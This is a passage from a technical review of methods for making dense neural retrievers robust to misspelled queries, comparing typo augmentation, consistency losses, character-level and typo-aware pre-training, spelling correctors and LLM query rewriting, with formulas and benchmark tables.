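| 10 | 0.334 | 0.258 | 20 hours |
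| 20 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 23 hours |
| 40 | 0.336 | 0.260 | 31 hours |
| 60 | 0.332 | 0.260 | 39 hours |

They recommend 40 typo versions of each query, but nearly all of the gain comes with the first 10 or 20. Going from 20 to 40 adds eight hours of training and improves the score on clean queries by only 0.001. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*, retrained the same method and also saw small gains, scoring 0.251 with one version, 0.258 with ten and 0.259 with 40. Using the extra versions in one more of the loss terms raised the score to 0.261 but made the batches in GPU memory larger. Extra versions probably add so little because a ranker that gets one random typo at a time is still trained on many different typos over a whole run.

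### Augmentation in a working shop search

Lin and colleagues adapted the coin toss for Walmart's product search, a dense retriever built on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). Walmart corrects spelling before the search, but some errors get through. The team changed the typo generator to sometimes insert a space into a word, because customers type "air tag" for "airtag", and to never alter a number, since changing one digit in "iPhone 14" gives a different product.

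The team measured the effect by adding its improvements to the retriever one at a time. Cleaner training labels raised the share of exact matches among the top 20 products by 6.69% over the old system, and adding typos to the training queries increased that gain to 7.25%. On a second test set, recall of products that human raters had marked as exact matches was 2.57% above the old system without the typos and 5.78% above it with them.

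These gains look small next to those on MS MARCO, but they are averages over all kinds of queries, most of which have no typo. Lin and colleagues do not report results for misspelled queries separately, so the size of the benefit for customers who make typos is unknown. The live test can't isolate it either, because the version that raised revenue by 0.31% combined typos with new labels and a new choice of irrelevant products.

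### Rankers built on large language models

All the gains described so far come from BERT-type models. Typo augmentation is not yet routine in newer systems. *A Data-Centric Approach to Multilingual E-Commerce Product Search* (2025), for example, describes a 2025 competition entry that relied heavily on augmentation with translated queries. The paper lists realistic misspellings only as future work.

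Large models may have less need for training on misspelled queries, because their pre-training on noisy web text already exposes them to typos, though without relevance labels. Li and colleagues consider this a possible reason why typos hurt the newer retrievers less, but they stress that their results do not establish it. A direct test would fine-tune the same large retriever with and without misspelled queries and change nothing else.

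Their drop rates at least indicate how much they could gain. On MS MARCO, a typo lowers GTE's score by about 3 to 5.5 points. If augmentation halved the loss, as it did for BERT, GTE would gain between 1 and 3 points. DIVER and ReasonEmbed each lose nearly 9 points, so they would gain more than 4. Augmentation is therefore more promising for these specialised retrievers, especially as their developers already fine-tune them on their own sets of queries and could add typos with almost no extra effort.

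## Training for the same output on clean and misspelled queries

Augmentation undoes only about half of the damage from typos. One likely reason is that its loss trains the model to find the right passage for each query but doesn't compare the model's outputs for a clean query and its misspelled copy. Consistency training adds a loss term that penalizes differences between these outputs.

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published five methods that train dense retrievers to give the same output for a clean query and its misspelled version. Some compare the two query vectors directly, and others compare the passage scores that the two queries produce. Some also push the vectors of different queries apart.

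In the formulas below, q is a clean query, q′ is its misspelled copy, d is a passage and s is the similarity score. "Ranking loss" means the usual training loss for a dense retriever.

### Pulling the query vectors together

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared the vectors directly in 2022, with a contrastive loss on the queries:

contrastive loss = −log( exp(s(q, q′)) / ( exp(s(q, q′)) + Σ exp(s(q, q⁻)) ) )

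This is the ranking loss with the misspelled copy, q′, in place of the relevant passage and other questions, q⁻, in place of the irrelevant passages. It moves a question's vector towards that of its misspelled copy and away from those of the other questions. Without the other questions in the loss, a retriever could make q and q′ agree perfectly by giving every question the same vector.

They added this contrastive term to the ranking loss in two ways. In the first, only the contrastive term used misspelled questions. In the second, the ranking loss used them too, as it does in augmentation. All terms had equal weight.

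Used alone, the contrastive term helped less than augmentation. On MS MARCO queries with typos, it raised MRR@10 from 0.151 to 0.194, while augmentation raised it to 0.220. This may be because the term is too easy to satisfy. If a question has a similarity of 12 to its misspelled copy and 3 to each of the other 47 questions in a batch, the contrastive loss is about 0.006, which leaves almost nothing for training to correct. But a question can be closer to its misspelled copy than to 47 mostly unrelated questions, and the copy can still fail to rank the right passage first among 8.8 million.

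Combining augmentation with the contrastive term gave the best score on misspelled queries, 0.228. It also raised the clean score from 0.283 to 0.291, so typos still lowered the score by 0.063, the same drop as with augmentation alone. The contrastive term therefore made the augmented retriever slightly better overall but no more robust to random typos. It helped a little more, adding 0.011, when typos fell in the words that a question shares with its passage, which are mostly names.

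The combined training also taught the retriever to do more than ignore misspelled words. At every level of word importance, the combined model did better than the standard retriever did with the misspelled word deleted. If the combined model had only learned to ignore misspelled words, the two should have done equally well.

### Matching the scores: Self-Teaching

A ranking depends on the scores that a query gives to passages, so Zhuang and Zuccon compared those instead. Their 2022 method, Self-Teaching, first turns a query's scores for a set of candidate passages into probabilities:

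P(d | q) = exp(s(q, d)) / Σ exp(s(q, dᵢ))

It does the same for the misspelled copy, with the same candidates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence then measures how far the two sets of probabilities are apart:

KL = Σ P(d | q′) · log( P(d | q′) / P(d | q) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise. The full loss is

loss = ranking loss(q) + KL

To see what the KL term does, suppose there are three candidate passages, only A is relevant, and a typo changes their scores as follows.

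| Passage | Clean score | Clean probability | Typo score | Typo probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (relevant) | 4 | 0.844 | 2 | 0.245 |
| B | 2 | 0.114 | 3 | 0.665 |
| C | 1 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.090 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence is

KL = 0.245 · log(0.245 / 0.844) + 0.665 · log(0.665 / 0.114) + 0.090 · log(0.090 / 0.042)
= −0.30 + 1.17 + 0.07 = 0.94

Most of this comes from B, which the ranker strongly favours for the misspelled query but not for the clean one. Raising A's score reduces the KL divergence at a rate of 0.53 per point, lowering B's reduces it by 0.55 per point, and changing C's has almost no effect. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's.

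Suppose after some training the misspelled query gives scores of 3, 2 and 1. The order is now correct, and a hinge loss with a margin of 1 would be zero. The KL divergence is still 0.10 because A leads B by 1 point instead of 2, so the KL term keeps widening the lead. Scores of 6, 4 and 3 would bring the divergence to zero even though they are all 2 points higher than the clean scores, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the ranking.

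The KL term contains no information about which passage is relevant. If the retriever ranks an irrelevant passage first for the clean query, the term trains it to do the same for the misspelled query. A retriever that gave every passage the same score would have a KL divergence of zero for every query, but the ranking loss on the clean query prevents this. Self-Teaching uses no relevance labels for misspelled queries, and the retriever learns to rank passages for them only from the clean query's scores.

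The method adapts knowledge distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns to reproduce the scores of a stronger "teacher". Here one model is both student and teacher, so developers don't have to train a separate teacher. Zhuang and Zuccon also apply a "stop-gradient", which prevents the KL term from changing the model through the clean query's scores. Otherwise the model could reduce the divergence by making the clean scores worse. They found that the stop-gradient made training more stable and the results slightly better.

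In the Self-Teaching experiments, each query had 128 candidate passages: one relevant passage, seven hard irrelevant ones that BM25 had ranked in its top 200, and 120 belonging to other queries in the batch. A BERT retriever's MRR@10 on misspelled MS MARCO queries was 0.228 with Self-Teaching, 0.215 with augmentation and 0.136 with standard training. The difference between Self-Teaching and augmentation was statistically significant on MS MARCO but not on the 2019 and 2020 TREC test sets, which have far fewer queries.

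### A frozen teacher: local ranking alignment

The teacher in Self-Teaching starts out untrained and changes at every step. Chen, Luo and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Dense Retrieval via Local Ranking Alignment* (2022), use a finished one. Their method, RoDR, has two stages:

1. They train a retriever on clean queries in the usual way and freeze it.
2. They make a copy and continue training it on altered queries, while the frozen original supplies the target scores for the clean versions.

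They illustrate the problem with the query "percentage of people with security clearance". Shortening "percentage" to "pct" moved the relevant passage from second place to fourth among its neighbours. The second stage trains the copy to restore the original order, with three terms:

loss = w₁ · ranking loss(q′) + w₂ · KL over passages + w₃ · KL over queries

The KL over passages is similar to Self-Teaching's term, but it compares the frozen model's scores for the clean query with the new model's scores for the altered one. It also puts the clean probabilities first in the formula, which gives the most weight to the passages most probable under the clean query. In the three-passage example, this changes the result from 0.94 to 0.81.

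For each passage, the KL over queries compares the match scores of the clean queries in the batch with those of their altered copies. If a typo makes an unrelated query match the passage too well, this term pushes the altered query away from the passage. For MS MARCO passages, the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ were 1, 1 and 0.2.

In the second stage, Chen and colleagues also changed the irrelevant passages, taking them from the frozen model's top 1,000 results. The copy therefore trained on the passages most likely to overtake the relevant one after a small shift in the query vector.

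RoDR trains on eight kinds of altered query, including misspellings, synonym swaps, back-translation and stopword removal. The variety may matter because training on a single kind of change can make a model worse at others, as Hagen and colleagues warn. Although only a fraction of its training queries contained typos, RoDR raised MRR@10 on misspelled queries from 0.155 to 0.250. It also raised MRR@10 on clean queries from 0.324 to 0.349, the largest such gain of the five methods.

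The alignment terms account for only part of this improvement. The table shows the result of each step separately, averaged over all eight kinds of altered query on MS MARCO.

| Training | Clean MRR@10 | Altered MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean queries only | 0.324 | 0.261 |
| Clean queries, then altered ones | 0.330 | 0.282 |
| RoDR without either alignment term | 0.343 | 0.297 |
| Full RoDR | 0.349 | 0.304 |
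| Full RoDR without the ranking loss | 0.338 | 0.296 |

The second and third rows appear to differ only in the irrelevant passages. Changing those passages improved the score on altered queries by 0.015, and the two alignment terms together added 0.007. The copy in the last row scored higher than the model in the second row, even without relevance labels in the second stage, because its frozen teacher already ranks well.

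RoDR also cut the loss caused by WordNet synonym swaps from 32% to 21%. The swaps were automatic and unchecked, so part of that gain may come from the model ignoring real changes of meaning. On ANTIQUE, Chen and colleagues used the hand-checked altered queries of Penha and colleagues. RoDR raised nDCG@10 from 0.255 to 0.273 on these queries and from 0.271 to 0.290 on the clean ones, so the share lost to the alterations hardly changed, at 6.1% before and 5.7% after.

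Training takes about 22.7 hours, compared with 10 hours for a standard retriever. Developers who already have a good retriever can skip the first stage. Chen and colleagues did this with three published models and reduced the average loss on altered queries for all three. ANCE improved the most, with its loss falling from 16.7% to 10.0%.

### Both directions at once: Dual Self-Teaching

Matching a misspelled query to its clean version helps less if the clean query sits close to other queries. A small remaining shift can then carry the misspelled query into the wrong neighbourhood. Tasawong and colleagues therefore combined Self-Teaching with a loss that spreads the clean queries out. Their method, Dual Self-Teaching (DST), has four terms:

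loss = (1 − β) · [ (1 − γ) · CE_P + γ · CE_Q ] + β · [ (1 − σ) · KL_P + σ · KL_Q ]

- CE_P is the ranking loss for the clean query, which pulls the query towards its relevant passage and away from irrelevant ones.
- CE_Q is the same loss in reverse. Given a passage, the model must pick out the clean query that belongs to it from all the clean queries in the batch, which pushes queries about different things apart.
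- KL_P is the Self-Teaching term, which matches the misspelled query's scores over passages to the clean query's.
- KL_Q matches, for each passage, the scores of the misspelled queries to those of the clean ones, much like RoDR's KL over queries.

The constants β, γ and σ balance the terms. Both KL terms are averages over 40 misspelled versions of each query and use a stop-gradient.

Tasawong and colleagues retrained the model with some of the terms removed. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO.

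| Terms used | Clean | Typo |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.336 | 0.260 |
| Without KL_Q | 0.335 | 0.257 |
| Without CE_Q | 0.337 | 0.251 |
| Only CE_P and KL_P | 0.336 | 0.249 |
| Without KL_P | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| Only CE_Q and KL_Q | 0.158 | 0.120 |
| Without CE_P | 0.114 | 0.087 |

The two passage terms, CE_P and KL_P, account for most of the improvement. But a KL term can't replace relevance labels. Without CE_P, the scores for clean queries are poor, and training the misspelled queries to match them produces a poor ranking for both. Adding KL_P to the two query terms even made the results worse (the last row compared with the one above it).

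The row with only CE_P and KL_P is essentially Self-Teaching with 40 misspelled versions of each query instead of one. It scored 0.249 on misspelled queries, compared with 0.237 for ordinary Self-Teaching in the same study. The extra versions and the query loss terms therefore each seem to account for about half of DST's lead over Self-Teaching, although the balance between the loss terms may also have differed.

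Tasawong and colleagues also plotted the cosine similarity of clean queries to their misspelled copies and to neighbouring queries. With standard training, the two distributions overlapped heavily, so a misspelled copy was often no closer to its clean query than a different query. DST separated the distributions best among the methods they plotted.

### Several misspelled versions as correct answers

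DST uses all 40 misspelled versions in its KL terms, but its CE_Q term treats only the clean query as the correct match for a passage. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas argued in 2024 that the misspelled versions are correct matches too. They replaced the single-answer loss with a multi-positive one:

multi-positive loss = −(1/K) · Σₖ log( exp(s(x, xₖ⁺)) / ( exp(s(x, xₖ⁺)) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)) ) )

x is the text to match, either a query or a passage, xₖ⁺ are its K correct matches, and x⁻ are the wrong ones. The loss pulls x towards all its correct matches at once. It compares each correct match only with the wrong ones, so it doesn't push the misspelled versions away from each other.

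The formula is the average of K ordinary contrastive losses. Picking one misspelled version at random at each step minimises the same quantity on average, but with more noise. This probably explains why the change made little difference to the 2022 contrastive method, whose MRR@10 on misspelled queries rose from 0.170 to 0.178. DST's MRR@10 rose by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant, but its gain in Recall@1000, from 0.893 to 0.902, was significant.

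The change made a large difference only to dual learning, which combines CE_P and CE_Q and had been trained without misspelled queries. Its score on misspelled queries rose from 0.140 to 0.213. Most of this gain is probably the ordinary benefit of augmentation, because the new loss added 40 misspelled versions of each query, together with the right passage. Before the change, dual learning scored the same on misspelled queries as a standard retriever, which suggests that spreading the queries out doesn't help until training also includes typos.

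### The results side by side

The figures below are for BERT retrievers on the MS MARCO development queries (MRR@10) or on Natural Questions (the share of questions with an answer in the top five passages). The drop rates are calculated from the scores. Rows are comparable only within the same study and dataset, because the studies trained different base retrievers and made typos differently.

| Study | Dataset | Training | Clean | Typo | Drop rate |
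|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022 | MS MARCO | Standard | 0.281 | 0.151 | 46% |
| | | Augmentation | 0.283 | 0.220 | 22% |
| | | Contrastive | 0.290 | 0.194 | 33% |
| | | Augmentation + contrastive | 0.291 | 0.228 | 22% |
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022 | Natural Questions | Standard | 67.3% | 49.5% | 26% |
| | | Augmentation | 66.5% | 60.7% | 9% |
| | | Contrastive | 66.3% | 55.5% | 16% |
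| | | Augmentation + contrastive | 67.5% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Zhuang and Zuccon, 2022 | MS MARCO | Standard | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% |
| | | Augmentation | 0.325 | 0.215 | 34% |
| | | Self-Teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 31% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | MS MARCO | Standard | 0.324 | 0.155 | 52% |
| | | Clean, then altered queries | 0.330 | 0.225 | 32% |
| | | RoDR | 0.349 | 0.250 | 28% |
| Tasawong and colleagues, 2023 | MS MARCO | Standard | 0.331 | 0.143 | 57% |
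| | | Augmentation | 0.334 | 0.227 | 32% |
| | | Augmentation + contrastive | 0.335 | 0.234 | 30% |
| | | Self-Teaching | 0.333 | 0.237 | 29% |
| | | DST | 0.336 | 0.260 | 23% |
| Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024 | MS MARCO | Standard | 0.331 | 0.140 | 58% |
| | | Contrastive | 0.321 | 0.170 | 47% |
| | | Contrastive, multi-positive | 0.322 | 0.178 | 45% |
| | | Dual learning, multi-positive | 0.335 | 0.213 | 36% |
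| | | DST | 0.334 | 0.259 | 22% |
| | | DST, multi-positive | 0.335 | 0.261 | 22% |

Comparing the augmentation rows across studies would be misleading. The same basic method has a drop rate of 22%, 34% or 32% on MS MARCO, depending on the study. The 22% comes from a test in which typos could fall on stopwords, where they do little harm.

Tasawong and colleagues made the fairest comparison, retraining five methods with the same settings. Most of the improvement came from augmentation, which raised the score on misspelled queries by 0.084. Adding the contrastive term raised it by another 0.007. Self-Teaching scored 0.010 above augmentation, and DST scored 0.033 above it. With DST, 40% of the original drop in score remained, compared with 57% with augmentation. None of the methods reduced the score on clean MS MARCO queries. The methods ranked in the same order when CharacterBERT replaced BERT.

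RoDR was not part of that comparison, so its rank is unknown. Its typo score of 0.250 is close to DST's 0.260, but its clean score was much higher, and it used different typos and irrelevant passages.

The small differences are also less certain with real typos. On DL-Typo, the set of 60 misspelled queries from a search log, the retrained contrastive and Self-Teaching models scored slightly below plain augmentation in nDCG@10 (0.387 and 0.392, against 0.398), while DST scored 0.432.

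### Related methods and later work

All five methods change the passage vectors as well as the query vectors, so a developer who adopts one has to encode the whole collection again. Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023), in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, avoid this by freezing the passage encoder and training only the query encoder. Their method, CAPOT, pulls noisy queries towards their clean versions and pushes them away from randomly chosen queries, with a loss on the distances between their vectors:

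max(0, ‖f(q) − f(q′)‖² − ‖f(q) − f(q⁻)‖² + ε)

Here f is the query encoder and ε is a margin. Used alone, this loss made the ranking collapse, because the query vectors drifted away from the passage vectors, which were fixed. Campos and colleagues therefore added an "anchor" term that penalises the distance between a clean query's new vector and its old one. Adapting a retriever for Natural Questions took less than an hour on one GPU. They report that CAPOT improves robustness about as much as augmentation.

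*Multilingual Semantic Retrieval for Apple Music Search* (Aggarwal, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a query-to-query contrastive loss on real pairs of queries instead of generated typos. Each pair consists of a failed query and the successful query that the same user typed next. The loss pulls the two together and pushes the failed query away from other users' successful ones. It has a weight of 0.2, against 0.8 for the loss that matches queries to songs, albums and other items.

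Adding the query-to-query loss raised Hit@10, the share of queries whose correct item appears in the top ten, from 0.54 to 0.56. The team also tried using failed queries as ordinary labelled examples, each paired with the item the user eventually found. In a smaller training run, removing these examples raised Hit@10 by 0.01, though the team cautions against reading much into the exact size of this gain. Both effects are small, but they suggest that aligning a failed query with its correction may be more useful than treating it as another labelled example. The published figures don't separate misspelled queries from other rewritten ones, so the gain on typos alone is unknown.

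*AntEmbed* (2026) applies score matching to a different task, training a fast embedding to reproduce the scores of a slower one that benefits from a reasoning step. It uses a stop-gradient and a multi-positive contrastive loss, and adds a term that pulls the two query vectors together, because score matching mainly controls how a query compares with its candidates and doesn't directly make the vectors agree.

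The same limit applies to Self-Teaching. With 128 candidates, a KL divergence of zero puts only 127 conditions on the difference between two 768-dimensional query vectors, so the vectors can still differ in ways that affect the scores of passages outside the batch. New candidates at each step reduce this problem but may not remove it. None of the five typo methods combines score matching with a direct comparison of the clean and misspelled vectors, so it is unclear whether *AntEmbed*'s extra term would help with typos too.

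## Character-level encoders, noisy pre-training and spelling correction

Consistency training changes only the last stage of a retriever's training, so the network still receives broken word pieces and its pre-training text still contains few typos. Even with DST, the best method in the side-by-side comparison, one typo lowered MRR@10 on MS MARCO by 23%. CharacterBERT instead replaces the tokenizer, ToRoDer and ToCoTR pre-train the network on misspelled text, and many search engines correct the query before passing it to the ranker.

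### Building a word's vector from its letters

CharacterBERT is a version of BERT without word pieces. El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, designed it for medical text, where BERT's general vocabulary cuts "paracetamol" into para, ce, tam and ol. The model turns each whole word into one vector:

1. It splits the word into characters and looks up a vector of 16 numbers for each.
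2. It slides 2,048 small filters along the characters. Each filter covers between one and seven neighbouring characters and gives a number for every position, which is high where the characters match the pattern that the filter has learned.
3. It keeps only the highest number from each filter, so every word now has 2,048 numbers, whatever its length.
4. Two more layers and a projection turn these into 768 numbers, the size of a BERT word-piece vector. The rest of the network is ordinary BERT.

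BERT's tokenizer splits "infromation" into four pieces, but CharacterBERT still gives it one vector, so the query keeps its length. Five of the nine three-letter sequences in "information" remain after the typo (inf, mat, ati, tio and ion). A three-letter filter that scored highest on one of these gives the same output unless one of the new sequences scores higher.

This protection is partial because half of the filters cover seven letters, and every seven-letter stretch of "information" contains at least one of the swapped letters. Short words are less protected. In "typo", a wrong inner letter changes every three-letter stretch.

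El Boukkouri and colleagues tested the effect of typos on judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another. With typos in 40% of the test words, CharacterBERT led BERT by about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point on clean text. However, CharacterBERT took 55 hours to pre-train, against 26.5 for BERT on the same hardware. At search time the two models run at nearly the same speed, because CharacterBERT has fewer tokens to process. Zhuang and Zuccon measured a delay of one millisecond per query.

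### What the encoder adds to the training loss

Zhuang and Zuccon trained BERT and CharacterBERT retrievers with each of three training methods, which separates the effect of the encoder from that of the training method. The table shows MRR@10 on misspelled MS MARCO queries. On clean queries, all six retrievers scored between 0.325 and 0.331.

| Training | BERT | CharacterBERT | Gain from CharacterBERT |
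|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.136 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| Augmentation | 0.215 | 0.251 | 0.036 |
| Self-Teaching | 0.228 | 0.263 | 0.035 |

CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching scored 0.127 above standard BERT. Self-Teaching alone accounts for 0.092 of that, so most of the gain comes from training on misspelled queries. The character encoder helps more when the training data contain typos, perhaps because the network still has to learn to interpret the slightly shifted vectors.

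Typos that changed more BERT tokens did more damage to standard BERT's rankings but less to those of CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching. A likely reason is that words BERT splits into many pieces tend to be long, and long words keep more of their letter patterns after one mistake.

On the 60 real misspelled queries of DL-Typo, CharacterBERT alone scored only slightly higher than BERT (nDCG@10 of 0.297 against 0.283). With Self-Teaching it reached 0.473, against 0.433 for BERT with the same training. It scored slightly lower than standard BERT on the corrected queries, 0.706 against 0.722. Zhuang and Zuccon calculated that switching to it becomes beneficial when about 8% of queries contain typos, although the advantage became statistically significant only at about 30%.

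Using CharacterBERT for the queries while keeping the old BERT vectors for the passages did significantly worse in early experiments, so switching to CharacterBERT means encoding the whole collection again.

### Typos in pre-training: ToRoDer

Zhuang and colleagues kept BERT's tokenizer and changed the pre-training instead. Their method, ToRoDer, takes a finished BERT model and continues its pre-training on the MS MARCO passages:

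1. A program selects 30% of a passage's tokens and hides most of them, as in BERT's original training. It also puts typos into 30% of the tokens, using the five generators from the augmentation experiments.
2. A full-size BERT encoder with 12 layers reads the damaged passage, guesses the hidden words and outputs one vector for the whole passage.
3. A decoder with only two layers receives this vector and a copy of the passage in which the hidden words and the misspelled words are all blank. It must fill in the original words.

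The decoder is too small to predict that much missing text by itself, so training pushes the encoder to store as much of the passage as possible in the one vector, including the correct forms of the misspelled words. The developers then discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder as a dense retriever.

Zhuang and colleagues tested which part of this matters by leaving out the typos, the decoder or both. They also fine-tuned the two versions that had a decoder both with and without Self-Teaching. The scores are MRR@10 on MS MARCO, and the drop rates are calculated from them.

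| Pre-training | Self-Teaching | Clean | Typo | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words only | No | 0.370 | 0.199 | 46% |
| Hidden words and typos | No | 0.365 | 0.317 | 13% |
| Hidden words, with decoder | No | 0.378 | 0.198 | 48% |
| Hidden words and typos, with decoder (ToRoDer) | No | 0.377 | 0.330 | 12% |
| Hidden words, with decoder | Yes | 0.374 | 0.274 | 27% |
| ToRoDer | Yes | 0.377 | 0.351 | 7% |

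Nearly all the robustness comes from the typos in pre-training. The decoder adds about 0.01 on both clean and misspelled queries, so it improves quality in general. Typos in pre-training also helped more than Self-Teaching in fine-tuning (0.330 against 0.274). One likely reason is that the encoder saw many more typos. At 2,048 passages per step for 80,000 steps, it was trained on about 164 million corrupted passages, most with several typos. Zhuang and Zuccon's Self-Teaching retrievers were trained on 16 queries per step for 150,000 steps, or 2.4 million queries, each paired with a copy that had a single typo.

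Misspelling just 10% of the training tokens raised the score on misspelled queries from 0.198 to 0.308. Above 30%, the gain levelled off and the score on clean queries began to fall.

The full method adds harder irrelevant passages and training on a cross-encoder's scores. It reached 0.408 on clean queries and 0.383 on misspelled ones, a drop of 6%. These figures somewhat overstate the method's robustness, because the test typos came from the same five generators as the training typos. On DL-Typo, ToRoDer's nDCG@10 fell by 13%, from 0.684 with correct spelling to 0.598 with real typos.

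Zhuang and colleagues also used data from a large commercial search engine, with about six real misspellings per query. They compared ToRoDer with CoCondenser, a retriever whose pre-training also compresses text into one vector but contains no typos. They fine-tuned both with Self-Teaching, and both scored about 0.835 on clean queries. On misspelled queries, ToRoDer scored 0.744 after fine-tuning on artificial typos and 0.775 after fine-tuning on real ones, while CoCondenser scored 0.619 and 0.656. Fine-tuning on real typos therefore worked better, but the gain was small compared with the gain from ToRoDer's pre-training. The company's spell-checker produced the clean versions of these queries, so the data probably underrepresent misspellings that no spell-checker can resolve.

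### Learning to correct text: ToCoTR

A retriever can also learn spelling correction explicitly. In *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced ToCoTR, which first trains T5, a text-to-text model, to restore misspelled MS MARCO passages. They put typos into a fifth of the words in 80% of the passages and surround each misspelled word with a pair of markers during training. They then fine-tune the model as a dense retriever that represents a text by T5's first output vector. The fine-tuning includes Self-Teaching and irrelevant passages that are hard to tell from relevant ones.

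Xie and colleagues also tried correction as a side task, adding the correction loss to the ranking loss with a weight of 0.1. Without the hardest irrelevant passages, this version scored 0.268 on misspelled MS MARCO queries, lower than the two-stage version's 0.298. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of using a single output vector to correct errors that can occur anywhere in the text.

The full two-stage retriever scored 0.344 on clean queries and 0.313 on misspelled ones, a drop of 9%. Removing the correction stage lowered the typo score to 0.287, and removing Self-Teaching lowered it to 0.273, so the correction training helped, but less than Self-Teaching. The markers added only 0.007. On the hand-checked misspellings of ANTIQUE questions, ToCoTR's nDCG@10 also fell by 9%, compared with 31% for a T5 retriever with standard training.

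### A spelling corrector in front of the ranker

The usual alternative is to correct the query with a separate program and then search with an ordinary retriever, leaving the ranker unchanged. All three groups compared their methods with such pipelines. Pyspellchecker is a free program that uses a dictionary and fixed rules. Microsoft's corrector, from Bing, was trained on large amounts of web data and user behaviour. SimLM is a strong retriever that was not trained on typos. The MS MARCO columns give MRR@10, and the last column gives nDCG@10 on the real typos in DL-Typo.

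| Study | System | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, typo | DL-Typo, typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Zuccon | CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.473 |
| | Pyspellchecker, then CharacterBERT | 0.279 | 0.234 | 0.462 |
| | Microsoft, then CharacterBERT | 0.326 | 0.305 | 0.714 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | ToRoDer | 0.408 | 0.383 | 0.598 |
| | Microsoft, then SimLM | 0.408 | 0.384 | 0.659 |
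| Xie and colleagues | ToCoTR | 0.344 | 0.313 | – |
| | Microsoft, then T5 retriever | 0.320 | 0.305 | – |
| | Google, then T5 retriever | 0.320 | 0.299 | – |

Fine-tuning for typos alone did not match a good corrector. On real typos, CharacterBERT with Self-Teaching trailed the Microsoft pipeline by a very large margin because the corrector repaired nearly all the damage. ToRoDer closed the gap on artificial typos but still trailed on real ones, though with 60 queries its deficit to the SimLM pipeline was not statistically significant. Microsoft's corrector may also have an advantage on MS MARCO because the queries come from Bing's logs.

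ToCoTR's lead over the pipelines is weaker evidence of robustness to typos than it seems. It was already 0.024 ahead on clean queries, and a typo lowered its score by 0.031, compared with 0.015 for the Microsoft pipeline. Without the hardest irrelevant passages, ToCoTR scored 0.298 on misspelled queries, slightly below that pipeline.

None of these comparisons paired a spelling corrector with a retriever trained on typos. Walmart's product search does, and adding typos to its training queries improved results even with the corrector in place.

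Calling an external spelling corrector slows down search. Xie and colleagues measured an average delay of 271 milliseconds for Microsoft's corrector and 437 for Google's, though Google's figure includes returning a full page of results. Searching the index took about 230 milliseconds and encoding the query at most 1.2, so calling Microsoft's corrector roughly doubled the total time. The delay depends on server load, and a search company could avoid the network delay by running a corrector on its own machines.

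### When correction does harm

A corrector can also change queries that were right. Pyspellchecker lowered the MRR@10 of a BERT retriever on clean MS MARCO queries from 0.325 to 0.276, because it found typos where there were none. On misspelled queries, it raised the score from 0.136 to 0.231. The two effects balance when about 34% of queries contain typos:

0.049 / (0.049 + 0.095) = 0.34

Even the high estimate cited by Hagen and colleagues, 26% of web queries, is below that, so this corrector would make the average result worse. Microsoft's corrector left scores on clean queries almost unchanged.

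Spelling correctors are most likely to wrongly change names and specialist terms, because a correct but rare word looks much like a mistake. *Trigger³* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a Chinese example. A user looking for the Lantern Rite, an event in the game Genshin Impact, mistyped the name of the game as something like "Yuan Province". A small correction model changed the query to "Source Province Lantern Rite", and a 7-billion-parameter language model changed it to "Lantern Festival", a real holiday. The user would probably have got better results with the original typo.

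Their remedy adds three small classifiers around the correctors. The first decides whether the query needs correcting, and the second decides whether to pass it from the small model to the language model, which takes more compute. The third can reject the correction and restore the user's original query. Their two test sets can't show how well this protects ordinary traffic, because 98% and 75% of their queries contain errors.

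When a language model writes an answer from retrieved passages, correcting a misspelled question can improve the answer even if the passages stay the same, a benefit that a robust retriever lacks. In the *QE-RAG* experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the answering model the corrected question with the passages retrieved for the misspelled one, and its answers improved. They were best when both the question and the passages were right. To limit overcorrection, the same researchers fine-tuned a language model to correct questions using passages from a typo-trained retriever. These passages can show the model that an unfamiliar name exists.

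### Rewriting queries with a language model

Some systems go beyond correcting spelling and use a language model to rewrite every query before the search. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested this with Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model instructed to clarify each query and add context while keeping its intent. The rewritten queries went to two BERT-sized dense retrievers, each tested with and without extra training on financial questions.

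The average effect on nDCG@10 depended on the collection:

- On FiQA (financial questions), it fell by 9.0%, and all four retrievers got worse.
- On SciFact (scientific claims), it hardly changed.
- On TREC-COVID (50 queries about the pandemic), it rose by 5.1%, which was only marginally significant.

The model replaced words in about 95% of the FiQA queries, both when the results improved and when they got worse. The effect depended on whether the new words matched those in the documents. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" raised one query's score from 0.32 to 0.87, because most of the documents use "COVID-19". But changing "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" to "rollover stock" lowered the score from 1 to 0, because the relevant document uses only "transfer". Changes to codes also lowered scores. The model turned "Tax: 1099 paper form" into a query about Form 1099-NEC, one variant of the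 form, and the score fell from 0.63 to 0.

A stricter prompt, which instructed the model to keep every technical term, name, number and acronym unchanged, reduced the share of FiQA queries that got worse from 35% to 24%. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini instead of Ministral still lowered the average score by 7.7%. Choosing which queries to rewrite helped little, because even perfect choices would have raised the score only from 0.500 to 0.530. Extra training on FiQA questions raised the two retrievers' scores by 1.4% and 4.3% without the risk of rewriting.

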